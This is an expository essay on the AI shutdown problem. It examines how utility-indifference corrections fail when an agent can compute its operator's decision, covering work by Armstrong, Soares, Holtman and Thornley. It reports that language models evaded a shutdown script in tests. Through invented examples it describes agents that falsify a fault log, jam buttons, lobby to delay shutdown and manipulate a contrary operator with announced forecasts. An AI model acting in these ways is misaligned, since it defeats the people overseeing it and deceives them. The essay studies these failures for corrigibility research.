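# What would have happened had the operator decided otherwise, when the agent can compute the operator's decision

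## An operator whose decision the agent can compute

Some designs for an artificial agent that accepts shutdown rely on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something gone differently. A human operator decides whether to press the agent's shutdown button. To ensure that the agent gains nothing by influencing her, its designers tie its payoff under one decision to what it would have received under the other. The agent therefore has to evaluate a decision that she does not make. This looks like ordinary forecasting when the agent is unsure what she will do. But when the agent knows enough about her to compute her decision beforehand, everything in its picture of the world points to one outcome, and it is unclear what a question about the other outcome refers to.

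Most of the tools for answering "what if" questions about a shutdown button come from philosophers, statisticians and decision theorists, who had worked on such questions for decades before the shutdown button came up.

### An agent inside the world it models

The standard theory of learning agents treats the agent as separate from its environment. The agent sends in actions and gets back observations and rewards, so it can treat the environment as a function from actions to observations and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can model the whole game without having to model himself. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve and has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than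 her environment, is made of the same sort of parts, and can reason about herself and change herself. An agent in Emmy's position is an *embedded agent*. Her choice of action is a fact about the world, and with enough self-knowledge she could work it out like any other fact.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal version of the same picture. It treats the environment as one large computation and the agent as a finite patch of it. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. The patch computes its output from an input and its internal state. The environment always has more capacity than any agent inside it, so no agent can carry a full copy of its world.

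The agent can carry a *world model*, an internal description from which it computes what will happen. An embedded agent's world model has to include the agent itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use "universe" to mean what is being modelled, which is the agent, its surroundings and any other agents, all evolving together. Their agents predict their own next actions along with their next observations.

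The operator is also part of the universe, and her brain is a physical system that takes in what she knows, $x$, and produces a decision, $d$. If the agent's world model describes this process well enough, it contains a function $f$ with $d = f(x)$, called her *decision function*. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) also treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, but applies the idea to the agent's own choices. $f$ doesn't have to simulate her brain neuron by neuron, and if she follows a simple rule, it can be written in one line.

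This problem closely resembles one in the theory of the agent's own choices. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, and the question is what "would happen" if it selected another. They remark that this question looks ill-defined at first sight, but that any embedded decision procedure still faces it. The same question arises if the operator's procedure replaces the agent's.

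Predicting the operator's decision well does not help the agent work out what would have followed from a different one, and may even hide that gap in its knowledge. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish a model of the environment, which covers how observations would respond to any sequence of actions, from a model of the joint process, which covers only what this agent and this environment in fact produce together. In their example, the environment holds a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, another leaves it alone, and a noisy reading of the bit follows each action. Predicting the readings under every possible sequence of actions requires a model with infinitely many states, because the bit can be left alone for any number of steps and each further reading shifts the best estimate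 of it. If a simple controller picks the actions and never leaves the bit alone more than twice before resetting it, a finite model predicts everything that will happen. That model has no entry for a third "leave it alone" in a row, since none occurs. An agent with that kind of compact model of its operator could forecast her decision perfectly and have nothing stored about what would follow from the other one.

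### Structural equations and background variables

To get answers about things that do not happen, a model has to include how each part depends on the others. The usual device is the structural equation, which gives one quantity as a function of its immediate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a gas grill for its example:

- Gas level := Gas connected × Gas knob
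- Flame := Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked := Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the other inputs are 0 or 1. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses := instead of = because causation runs only from the right-hand side to the left. For example, turning the knob changes the meat, but swapping in a steak from the neighbour's grill leaves the knob where it was.

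Four variables in the grill model have no equation: the gas connection, the knob, the igniter and whether the meat is on. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) describes such exogenous or *background* variables as conditions for which the model contains no explanatory mechanism. Their values determine the values of all the other variables. Pearl's definition allows uncertainty, all of which comes from a probability distribution over the background variables. The equations then determine the distribution over the other variables.

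Which variables count as background depends on where the modeller stopped. The knob setting is a background variable only because nobody has modelled the cook. If the modeller adds an equation that sets the knob according to how the cook likes his steak, the knob setting becomes a result, as the flame already is.

A formal model of a shutdown button can treat the operator's decision as an outside input that has no equation and may take either value, or as a variable with its own equation. Many of the difficulties would never come up under the first approach. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) takes the second approach. In its version of the shutdown problem, only the AI's own decisions lack equations, because the designer gets to choose them. The human's request to shut down, $H$, has an equation whose inputs can include things the AI has influenced. In the paper's running example,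 a chatbot earns its reward by prolonging conversations, and may shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop. The equation for $H$ also has a random term, and removing that term leaves an equation of the form $d = f(x)$.

### Learning that something is so, and supposing that it were

Consider two sentences about the murder of John F. Kennedy:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
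- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Almost everyone accepts the first, and few accept the second. (The pair goes back to the philosopher Ernest Adams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, his 1970 versions were about whether Kennedy is, or would be, alive today, and he called them justified or unjustified because he did not think conditionals could be true or false.) The two share an "if" part, or *antecedent*, that Oswald did not do it, but they differ in how one uses it.

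Pearl reads the antecedent of the first sentence as new evidence. We keep what we know, above all that Kennedy was killed, give up the belief that Oswald did it, and see what follows. Let $O$ mean that Oswald shot him, $S$ that someone else did, and $K := O \text{ or } S$ that Kennedy was killed. If $K$ is true and $O$ is false, then $S$ must be true.

To evaluate the second sentence, we change the model by rolling history back and rerunning it with Oswald, for whatever reason, not firing. We no longer hold Kennedy's death fixed, so the rerun determines whether he dies. If Oswald acted alone, $S$ is false and stays false, so $K$ is false and Kennedy lives.

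In probability theory the evidential operation is conditioning. The probability of $B$ given $A$ is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)},$$

which amounts to discarding every possibility in which $A$ is false and rescaling what is left. Statisticians know well how far this can stray from the counterfactual. Sjölander works with a standard case, a genetic lesion that makes people likelier to smoke and also likelier to get cancer. Comparing the average welfare of those who smoke with that of those who don't is conditioning. Comparing how people would fare if all of them smoked with how they would fare if none did is the counterfactual comparison. Even if smoking were harmless the first comparison would make it look bad, because smokers more often have the lesion.

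artint.info's *11.5 Counterfactual Reasoning* works through a case Pearl devised, in which two people act on one signal. A captain decides whether to order two shooters to fire at a prisoner. Each shooter nearly always does as ordered, and one bullet is enough to kill. If you learn only that the second shooter did not fire, then there was probably no order, the first shooter probably held fire too, and the prisoner is probably alive. But if you know that the second shooter did fire, and you ask what would have happened if he hadn't, the prisoner would probably be dead anyway, because the captain probably gave the order and the first shooter probably fired too.

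The choice between "did" and "had" doesn't always show which of the two operations, evidence or supposition, a speaker means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives an example from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington in which the FBI has narrowed the suspects to Oswald and Jones, brings in both, and arrests Oswald. The director explains that they brought in Jones because, if Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones. This is true as a remark about the evidence, but false as a remark about what would have happened in Dallas without Oswald. Even without the evidential reading, a counterfactual can depend on what the speakers hold fixed. W. V. Quine's example was Caesar in command in the Korean War, who would have used the atom bomb if we hold his ruthlessness fixed, and catapults if we hold fixed the weapons he knew.

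### The operator, the deputy and the log

An invented case, with invented numbers, is small enough to work through by hand.

An agent runs a machine that may have a fault. A log shows a fault exactly when there is one. The operator reads the log and presses the shutdown button if it shows a fault. The log does show a fault, so she will press the button. At a second site, a deputy reads the same log and applies the same rule to his own button, which stops the machine there. The operator also monitors her button. If its state ever differs from what she decided, she assumes something has gone wrong with it and cuts the mains power to her site. The agent's world model includes all of this.

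In the equations, 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no":

- Fault: $F = 1$
- Log: $L := F$
- Operator's decision to press: $D := f(L)$, where $f(1) = 1$ and $f(0) = 0$
- Deputy's decision to press: $D' := f(L)$
- Button down at the operator's site: $B := D$
- Mains power cut: $C := 1$ if $B \neq D$, otherwise $0$

The fault is the only background variable. The agent's payoff depends on how things end at the operator's site, with 2 more if the second site is running:

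| At the operator's site | Second site stopped | Second site running |
|---|---|---|
| The button shuts the agent down | 4 | 6 |
| The operator cuts the power | 3 | 5 |
| The agent runs on, with the fault | 6 | 8 |
| The agent runs on, without a fault | 8 | 10 |

The agent does better running than stopped, which is why shutdown is a problem. A power cut is worse for it than an orderly shutdown.

The deputy's decision always matches the operator's, though neither decision affects the other, and no equation has $D$ on one side and $D'$ on the other. The operator and deputy agree because they read the same log and compute the same function, and, as Soares and Fallenstein put it, identical algorithms produce identical outputs. Meulemans and colleagues expect looser versions of this to be common, since agents may share an origin or independently arrive at the same way of doing a task. Two employees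 with the same rulebook are a simple example.

The equation for the mains power matters only under a supposition that makes the button's state differ from the operator's decision. As long as the line above it holds, the button's state is her decision, and she never cuts the power.

The agent can easily run the equations forward: there is a fault, the log shows it, the operator and the deputy both press, the power stays on, and the agent gets 4. If the agent had not yet read the log, it could have treated the operator's decision as evidence. On learning that she would not press, it could have inferred that there was no fault and that the deputy would not press either. With the log in its model, the agent can't condition on her not pressing, because that has probability zero and the formula for conditional probability would require dividing by it.

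What the agent would have got if she had not pressed depends on which of the six lines above we change so that she doesn't press.

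## Utility indifference and the decision that has probability zero

The earliest proposal for making an agent accept shutdown changes none of the six lines. It relies on conditional probabilities, so it works only while the agent's model gives both outcomes a nonzero probability.

### The shutdown problem

A program that cannot interfere with its off switch is easy to switch off. The trouble starts with an agent that could disable the switch, mislead the people in charge of it, or build a successor without one. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call the task of designing such an agent the *shutdown problem*. They look for a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for the agent to maximise, under which the agent

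- shuts down if someone presses the button,
- does not try to prevent the press,
- does not try to bring the press about,
- builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too,
- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down does not keep an agent indifferent to shutdown. If the reward is less than the agent expects from continuing to run, it gains by preventing anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If the reward is more, it gains by getting someone to press the button, and it might do harm on purpose to alarm its programmers into pressing it. The reward has to match what the agent would have got by continuing to run, and that amount changes over time. If an agent starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery, the fixed reward becomes too small, and the agent gains by preventing shutdown.

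Language models have already resisted shutdown in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script and kept answering 88 to 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

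### Armstrong's correction

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed an adjustment that computes the matching reward from the agent's own utility function. According to Arbital's encyclopaedia entry of the same title, this was the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem. Armstrong imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns on its makers. Before defecting, a clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. It would have no reason to do so if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully. To set those two values equal by hand, the designers would have to know how much the AI values defection, and if they knew that, they could just lower it. Armstrong therefore wanted a method that works on a utility function nobody fully understands.

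Let $X$ be an event with two outcomes. $X = 1$ stops the agent and has probability $p$, while $X = 0$ lets it run on and has probability $1 - p$. Take every possible world in which $X$ takes place, and sort these worlds into groups so that all the worlds in a group share the same history up to $X$. Each group $E$ then divides into $E_1$, the worlds where $X = 1$, and $E_0$, the worlds where $X = 0$. Write $u$ for the agent's original utility function and $U(S)$ for the average utility in a set of worlds $S$, weighted by probability:

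$$U(S) = \frac{\sum_{\omega \in S} P(\omega)\,u(\omega)}{P(S)}.$$

The corrected utility $v$ is the same as $u$ except in the worlds where $X = 1$. There it is

$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

The correction subtracts the agent's expected utility from being stopped and adds the expected utility it would have had from running on. Suppose a group has two equally likely worlds with $X = 1$, with utilities 2 and 6, and its worlds with $X = 0$ average 9. Then $U(E_1)$ is 4 and the correction is $+5$. This raises the two utilities to 7 and 11, which also average 9. They still differ by 4, so an agent that has to stop still prefers the better way of stopping.

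The proof of indifference takes one line. Every world in $E_1$ gets the same correction, so the average shifts by that amount. Writing $V$ for averages of $v$,

$$V(E_1) = U(E_1) - U(E_1) + U(E_0) = U(E_0) = V(E_0).$$

Armstrong then proves that the agent's choices before $X$ do not depend on $p$. Anything the agent learns before $X$ is about the history up to $X$, which all the worlds in a group share. New evidence therefore rules out a whole group or none of it, and cannot upset the balance within a group. The agent's expected corrected utility in group $E$ is

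$$p\,V(E_1) + (1-p)\,V(E_0) = U(E_0).$$

Since $p$ has dropped out, the agent gains nothing by raising or lowering it.

Only $U(E_0)$ remains, so the agent plans as if $X = 0$ were certain. A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong's online post about the idea, pointed this out and suggested getting the same behaviour by editing the agent's beliefs so that every world with $X = 1$ has probability zero and the rest are scaled up. Armstrong agreed that the behaviour would be the same but preferred to leave the beliefs alone, since the agent would otherwise see something happen that it had considered impossible. The commenter also doubted that the explosives would help much, because an agent that ignored them would still act cooperative until it could survive every other countermeasure.

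Another critic in that discussion proposed buying a lottery ticket and arranging to be killed if it lost. In nearly all the worlds where the buyer survives, the ticket won, so the compensation for dying seems to be the value of a win. Armstrong answered that the draw happens before $X$, so the worlds with a losing ticket are grouped separately, and the compensation in them is only the value of having lost and survived. The critic accepted this, but the answer requires that both outcomes of $X$ remain possible even after a losing draw.

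### A press the agent foresees

In the worked example, let $X = 1$ if the operator presses the button and $X = 0$ if she doesn't. The agent has read the log and is certain that she will press, so the set $E_0$ has probability zero. $U(E_1)$ is 4, but $U(E_0)$ is zero divided by zero.

Armstrong anticipated this problem, writing that an AI that rules out $X = 0$ beforehand has to correct the utility of possible worlds using the utility of impossible ones. His definition of $X$ allows any probabilistic event, even the future value of the stock market, but he advises using a quantum measurement, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, accordingly makes $X$ a chance event that very rarely blocks the signal on the wire leading from the button. In a footnote, he considers setting the chance of a block to zero, but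 warns that this might interfere with the AI's computation of counterfactuals.

A human press also violates an independence assumption that Armstrong's method uses elsewhere. An agent often can't yet tell which of several groups it is in. Armstrong proves that it may then lump the groups together, correct with the joint averages, and refine the correction later. The proof assumes that $X$ is independent of everything before it, so that $p$ is the same in every group, but the operator's press depends on the log. Before reading the log, the agent can lump together the worlds with a fault and the worlds without one. The worlds where she presses are worth 4 and the others 10, so the correction is $+6$. Once the agent reads the log, it has to split the lump into a group where she certainly presses and a group where she certainly doesn't, and the correction becomes undefined.

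Armstrong has another version that doesn't use averages. It describes each world by the values of its variables, and gives each world where $X$ happened the utility of the world that differs from it only in $X$. This involves no probabilities, so it avoids division by zero. In the worked example, though, the equations allow no such world. If we change only the button's state, the operator has decided to press, her button is up, and the mains power is still on, which violates the equation for the mains power. The agent would need a utility for a world that its model rules out.

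*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a later survey, keeps the division. To make an agent behave as if an event could never happen, its method averages the reward over the histories without the event and divides by the probability that the event doesn't happen. The method applies only to events whose probability the agent cannot influence.

### The correction in *Corrigibility*

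Soares and colleagues, Armstrong among them, took over the correction but put the programmers' own press in the place of the chance event. In their model the agent takes an action $a_1$, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a final action. It has one utility function for normal operation, $U_N$, and another for shutdown, $U_S$. If the programmers press, the agent gets $U_S$ plus

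$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a_1].$$

These two terms correspond to $U(E_0)$ and $U(E_1)$. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent then values any first action at $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1]$, and so has no incentive to change the probability of a press. But because they dropped the grouping by history, their expectations depend only on $a_1$, and the lottery problem returns.

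In one example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It can also build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expectation given "not pressed" is 10, and it builds the arm. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, reproduced this behaviour in a simulated car factory, where an agent makes petrol cars until people press a button to end their production. The agent could gamble one step's output, double or nothing, with an arm that pressed the button if it lost. At the winning probabilities Holtman tried, from 0.3 to 0.7, an agent without any correction gambled only at 0.7, while the agent with the correction from *Corrigibility* gambled every time.

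Bringing back the grouping by history would not solve the problem the arm creates. Once the arm is in place, the button is never up in a world where the coin lands tails, so $U(E_0)$ for tails is again zero divided by zero. Armstrong could answer the lottery critic only because whether a losing ticket led to the explosion depended on a quantum event.

The correction has another defect, which would remain even if every probability were well above zero. The agent will not accept the slightest loss of $U_N$ to keep its shutdown mechanism working, however much the damage would lower $U_S$. If it writes control software for heavy machinery, it won't put any effort into making the machines stop when someone presses the button. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a small game in which shutdown gives the agent exactly the utility it would otherwise expect on reaching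 the button. The agent still goes around the button if doing so brings a trivial gain, for example from reusing the button's parts.

Soares and colleagues compare the arm-building to "managing the news", a standard complaint against decision theories that treat one's own acts as evidence. They suggest that using counterfactual instead of conditional reasoning might fix the problem, which could mean setting the button's state by an intervention, but they leave the idea to future work.

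Holtman came across the undefined term in his simulations. His agent predicts the future by running a copy of the simulator, so one step before the press it is certain that the press will happen, and $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1]$ is undefined. Holtman had the simulator use zero for this term. The agent could lobby to move the press earlier or later, and with this value it lobbied for a delay at every level of lobbying power he reports. He adds that no other constant would have produced the right balance.

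He also tried removing both conditions, leaving $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid a_1]$. This is always defined, and agents with little lobbying power then did not try to influence the press. Agents with more power lobbied for an earlier press. The calculation goes back one step and rescores the nine petrol cars from the last round of lobbying, at 2 each under the normal rewards and $-2$ each under the shutdown rewards. This gives a bonus of 36, which the agent would like to collect early.

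### Why taking a limit does not help

The usual way to handle zero over zero is to take a limit. We give the operator a tiny chance of not pressing, compute $U(E_0)$, and let the chance shrink towards zero. This works if the limit is the same however the chance shrinks, but in the worked example the limit depends on how it shrinks.

The button might stick in the up position when the operator decides to press it. In that case, she notices and cuts the power. The deputy's button works, so the second site stops as well. The agent gets 3, and the correction is $3 - 4 = -1$.

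Or the log might have been clean and the agent misread it. Then there is no fault, neither the operator nor the deputy presses, and both sites keep running. The agent gets 10, and the correction is $10 - 4 = +6$.

If the agent gives the stuck button probability $s$ and the clean log probability $c$, then

$$U(E_0) = \frac{3s + 10c}{s + c}.$$

Only the ratio of $s$ to $c$ matters, and the ratio need not change as both shrink.

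| Ratio of $s$ to $c$ | $U(E_0)$ | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| stuck button only | 3 | −1 |
| 1000 to 1 | 3.007 | −0.993 |
| 1 to 1 | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| 1 to 1000 | 9.993 | +5.993 |
| clean log only | 10 | +6 |

Every row holds whether the total chance is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. We can get any limit from 3 to 10 by choosing how $s$ and $c$ go to zero.

An engineer could measure how often buttons stick and how often agents misread logs, and use the real ratio. That would give a definite but odd number. If the manufacturer fitted a better spring, buttons would stick less often and the agent's compensation for being shut down would go up, even though nothing about the operator or her decision had changed. And in the worlds with a stuck button, she still decides to press, so they aren't cases of her deciding otherwise.

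Armstrong's grouping by history doesn't settle the matter, because in a deterministic world the full history up to $X$ fixes $X$, and so no group contains both outcomes. A world with a clean log and a world with a rusty spring both have different histories from the actual world, so both belong in other groups. To get both outcomes into one group, the designer has to leave something out of the history, and what she leaves out determines how the button could have stayed up. If she omits the state of the spring, $U(E_0)$ is 3, and if she omits the log, it is 10.

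The choice can decide whether the agent tampers with the log. Suppose the agent can make the log look clean without losing any utility. Then neither the operator nor the deputy would press, and the agent would keep running with its fault while the second site also kept running, an outcome worth 8. By the result from *Corrigibility*, the agent values leaving the log alone at $U(E_0)$, so it falsifies the log if $U(E_0)$ is 3 but not if it is 10. The agent is indifferent when $U(E_0)$ is 8, which happens when misread logs make up five sevenths of the remaining chance that the operator doesn't press.

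### Predicted lotteries with and without the press

Some results about the shutdown problem use no correction term and still need a value for the outcome that won't happen. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents that choose between lotteries (probability distributions over courses of events). In the basic setting, an agent can leave the button alone, in which case the probability of a press is $g$, try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to $f$, or try to cause one, which raises it to $h$, with $0 \le f < g < h \le 1$. For each action, the agent predicts a lottery $P$ that it will face if the button is pressed and a lottery $U$ if it isn't.

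The First Theorem holds for agents that meet six conditions, including that they plan at least one step ahead, have transitive preferences, want better chances of what they prefer, and don't mind manipulating the button in itself. If such an agent prefers $U$ to $P$, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if it prefers $P$ to $U$, it will reliably try to cause it. The proof treats preventing the press as the mixture $fP + (1-f)U$ and leaving the button alone as $gP + (1-g)U$, with $f < g$, so preventing puts more weight on $U$.

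The Second Theorem makes it unlikely that the agent lacks a preference between a short life and a long one. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If each life contains 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. An agent that can compare any two options and has transitive preferences can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs. The Third Theorem shows that patient agents will give something up to influence the button. In Thornley's example, an agent gives up 50 facts now to avoid shutdown and discover 101 at the next step. Thornley notes that these results don't apply to agents with Armstrong's correction, which violate one of the conditions because their preference between two lotteries depends on what other options are available.

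The Second and Third Theorems rank courses of events directly, so they need no probabilities. Predicting what an agent will do about its button requires the First Theorem, which needs both $P$ and $U$. Thornley's inequalities put $g$ strictly between 0 and 1, so an agent that leaves the button alone is never certain whether it will be pressed. They do allow $f = 0$, where prevention always works and the lottery $P$ after "prevent" is conditional on something impossible. That lottery can still be copied from the lottery $P$ after "leave", because Thornley stipulates that the agent's action changes only the chance of a press and not what follows from one.

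In the worked example $g$ is 1, which the inequalities exclude. If we try the same trick and copy the missing $U$ from what happens when the agent prevents the press, the value depends on how the agent prevents it. If it jams the button, the operator cuts the power and the agent gets 3. That is less than the 4 it gets from an orderly shutdown, so it would rather she pressed. If it falsifies the log, it gets 8 and would rather she didn't.

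Thorstad argues that the First Theorem leaves out the most important case, in which people have asked the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Thorstad adds a stage at which a human may make a request before the agent chooses. A request is evidence that continuing to run could be catastrophic, so many agents that receive one will come to prefer shutdown. Agents that care about human wishes will also dislike manipulating the button after a request, which violates one of Thornley's conditions. Thornley had already objected to training agents to dislike manipulation, because nobody can yet check that such an aversion is general or strong enough. Thorstad answers that this matters only if agents are otherwise inclined to ignore emphatic warnings, a claim that needs its own argument.

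With requests added, Thorstad's agent still compares, for each action, what follows a request if it shuts down with what follows if it keeps running. If the agent can compute the operator's decision, it can also compute her request, so it learns nothing new when the request arrives. If it is certain that she will press the button after making the request and that the button will work, its model gives probability zero to the branch where she asks and it keeps running. That branch contains the catastrophe that is supposed to make the agent prefer shutdown.

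## Whether an agent inside the world can be certain of the decision beforehand

The correction for utility indifference breaks down when the agent is certain of the operator's decision before she makes it. An agent might never be certain beforehand. The operator's decision may depend on something the agent has yet to do, she may find out what the agent expects and do the opposite, or she may decide before the agent has finished working out what she will do.

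### Her responses and her decision

In the worked example the agent knows all of $f$. But if it can falsify the log, it can't tell from $f$ what the operator will decide, because the log's contents depend on a choice the agent hasn't made yet. Until it makes that choice, it knows only how she would respond to each input.

The correction still fails under this uncertainty. Suppose the agent assigns a 90% probability to leaving the log alone and 10% to falsifying it. "Not pressed" then has a probability of 10%, and the expected utility given "not pressed" is 8. But 8 is the payoff for falsifying the log, since the operator would fail to press only if the agent falsified it. An agent that took 8 as the value of the operator deciding otherwise would be using the value of its own tampering.

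The expectations in *Corrigibility* are also conditional on the agent's action, which removes the uncertainty about what the operator will do. If the agent leaves the log alone, the operator is certain to press the button, so the term for "not pressed" is undefined. If the agent falsifies the log, she is certain not to press it, so the term for "pressed" is undefined.

The agent might try to predict its own action first and infer the operator's decision from that. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that a forecast of one's own decision is unusual because making it makes it true. She compares it to asking a machine what answer it is about to display. Any answer the machine displays will be correct, so it may as well display the one whose effects it prefers. Roughly, she advises treating one's own decision as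 a free variable and forming expectations about everything else conditional on each value it could take. The shutdown agent would then list the operator's response to each of its own possible actions.

### An operator who does the opposite

One of those actions is to tell the operator what she is going to do. Suppose she is determined to prove the agent wrong. Let $p$ be the announced forecast, 1 for "press" and 0 for "not press". Her decision is then

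$$D := 1 - p.$$

If the agent announces a forecast $p$ of the operator's decision $D$, where each is 0 or 1, and the operator then does the opposite, then $D = 1 - p$. A correct forecast needs $p = D$, so $p = 1 - p$. Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation, so every forecast the agent can announce is wrong.

The agent can still forecast the operator's decision correctly if it keeps the forecast secret. If the agent announces 0, she will press, and the agent can work this out before it speaks. Her decision depends on what the agent announces, not on a different forecast it holds in memory. So the agent can be certain of her decision but unable to tell her what it is.

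Her defiance also gives the agent a way to control her. Suppose the deputy still goes by the log. If the agent announces that she won't press, she presses, and the agent gets 4. If it announces that she will press, she doesn't, the deputy stops the second site, and the agent keeps running with its fault and gets 6. So an agent that is free to choose its forecast will tell her that she is about to press.

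An agent's actions can reveal its forecast even if it never announces it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives the example of an insurer who looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover collisions. The driver sees that the insurer expects another accident, drives more carefully, and doesn't have one. In the same way, an agent that starts saving its work and closing its files shows the operator that it expects to be shut down.

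The agent can sometimes make a correct forecast by announcing a probability. If the agent announces that the operator will press with probability $q$, and she responds by pressing with probability $1 - q$, then $q = \tfrac12$ is correct. Scriven thought that a determined chooser could defeat statistical forecasts just as easily, by doing what the forecaster expects $r$% of the time only $(100 - r)$% of the time, but this method fails when $r$ is 50. If the operator's response varies continuously with $q$, at least one $q$ is correct, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to meet the diagonal. To defeat every probability, her response therefore has to jump. For example, she could press for certain whenever $q$ is at most one half, and never when it is higher. Scriven relies on such a jump when he discusses Herbert Simon's proof that pollsters can publish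 accurate forecasts to voters who react to them. He points out that voters may switch sides exactly at 50%, where the predicted winner changes, and then there may be no accurate forecast to publish.

### The paradox of predictability

If the world is deterministic, a predictor that knew enough about the past and the laws of nature could apparently predict anything. Yet it is easy to build something that defies predictions. Ismael's example is a box that flashes green when someone feeds it the prediction "red", and red when the prediction is "green". Philosophers call this conflict the *paradox of predictability*. Applied to the operator, it consists of five claims that can't all be true:

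1. The predictor has enough information to settle what she will decide.
2. It finishes its calculation in time.
3. She learns the forecast early enough to react.
4. She does the opposite of any forecast she learns.
5. The forecast is correct.

The fourth claim is the least disputed, since a simple circuit can satisfy it. Scriven used an experiment on himself to argue that a person could defy the forecast of a predictor who knew everything about her, not just guesses. Somebody guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. An all-knowing predictor would also have to say either "left" or "right", so each guess has an even chance of matching what it would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess has matched is 1 in 1,024.

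Scriven's main argument concerns predictions that are never announced. The chooser knows what information the predictor has, can calculate everything that follows from it before she has to choose, and cares more about escaping prediction than about which option she gets. Suppose the information implies a true forecast, say that she will press. She can derive this too, so she doesn't press, and the forecast is false. Scriven concluded that the information implies either a false forecast or none. He considered this a much stronger result than the familiar one about public forecasts: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." If he is right, the agent can't be certain of a defiant operator's decision even in private.

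Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in this argument. The predictor has to calculate what the chooser will do, including her calculations, while she has to reproduce the predictor's calculation. How much each of them needs to calculate therefore depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts would let both of them finish, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe it. To take a simple case, suppose that reproducing somebody's calculation always takes at least one step more than the calculation itself. If the agent takes $a$ steps and the operator $o$, both can finish only if

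$$a \ge o + 1 \quad\text{and}\quad o \ge a + 1,$$

which is impossible. If the agent finishes and she doesn't, she never learns the forecast and it comes true. If the agent doesn't finish, it has no forecast and can only guess.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be a chooser who escapes it, but it doesn't follow that there could be a chooser who escapes every predictor, as Scriven wanted. They also consider a chooser who can delay her choice for as long as she likes. The predictor can then have unlimited time too, and each keeps calculating until the other is done. Unless Scriven's hidden premise is true, neither ever stops, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

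This reply favours the shutdown agent, which presumably calculates much faster than a person. A human operator can't reproduce the agent's forecast in her head, so she has to hear it from the agent or infer it from its actions.

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes a case in which the predictor's speed doesn't matter. A predictor has to write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time, and a contrary voter sees the slip before voting in a referendum. She has time to react and needs to calculate almost nothing, so a faster predictor does no better. Rummens and Cuypers present this as an answer to Lewis and Richardson, but Lewis and Richardson were criticising an argument about a different case, in which the chooser works out the forecast herself. If she has to do that, it matters who finishes first.

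Their more useful point is that requiring a correct forecast adds an equation but no new unknown. In a deterministic world, the starting conditions already fix both the number on the slip, $P$, and the vote, $A$, so nothing guarantees that a third equation, $P = A$, also holds. An outside observer's forecast, $P^*$, isn't one of the world's events. It is a new unknown, so $P^* = A$ always has a solution. Scriven was therefore wrong to conclude that the information implies no true forecast. If the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer, the vote will be 1. Rummens and Cuypers note that even the predictor can know this, although writing it down would make it false.

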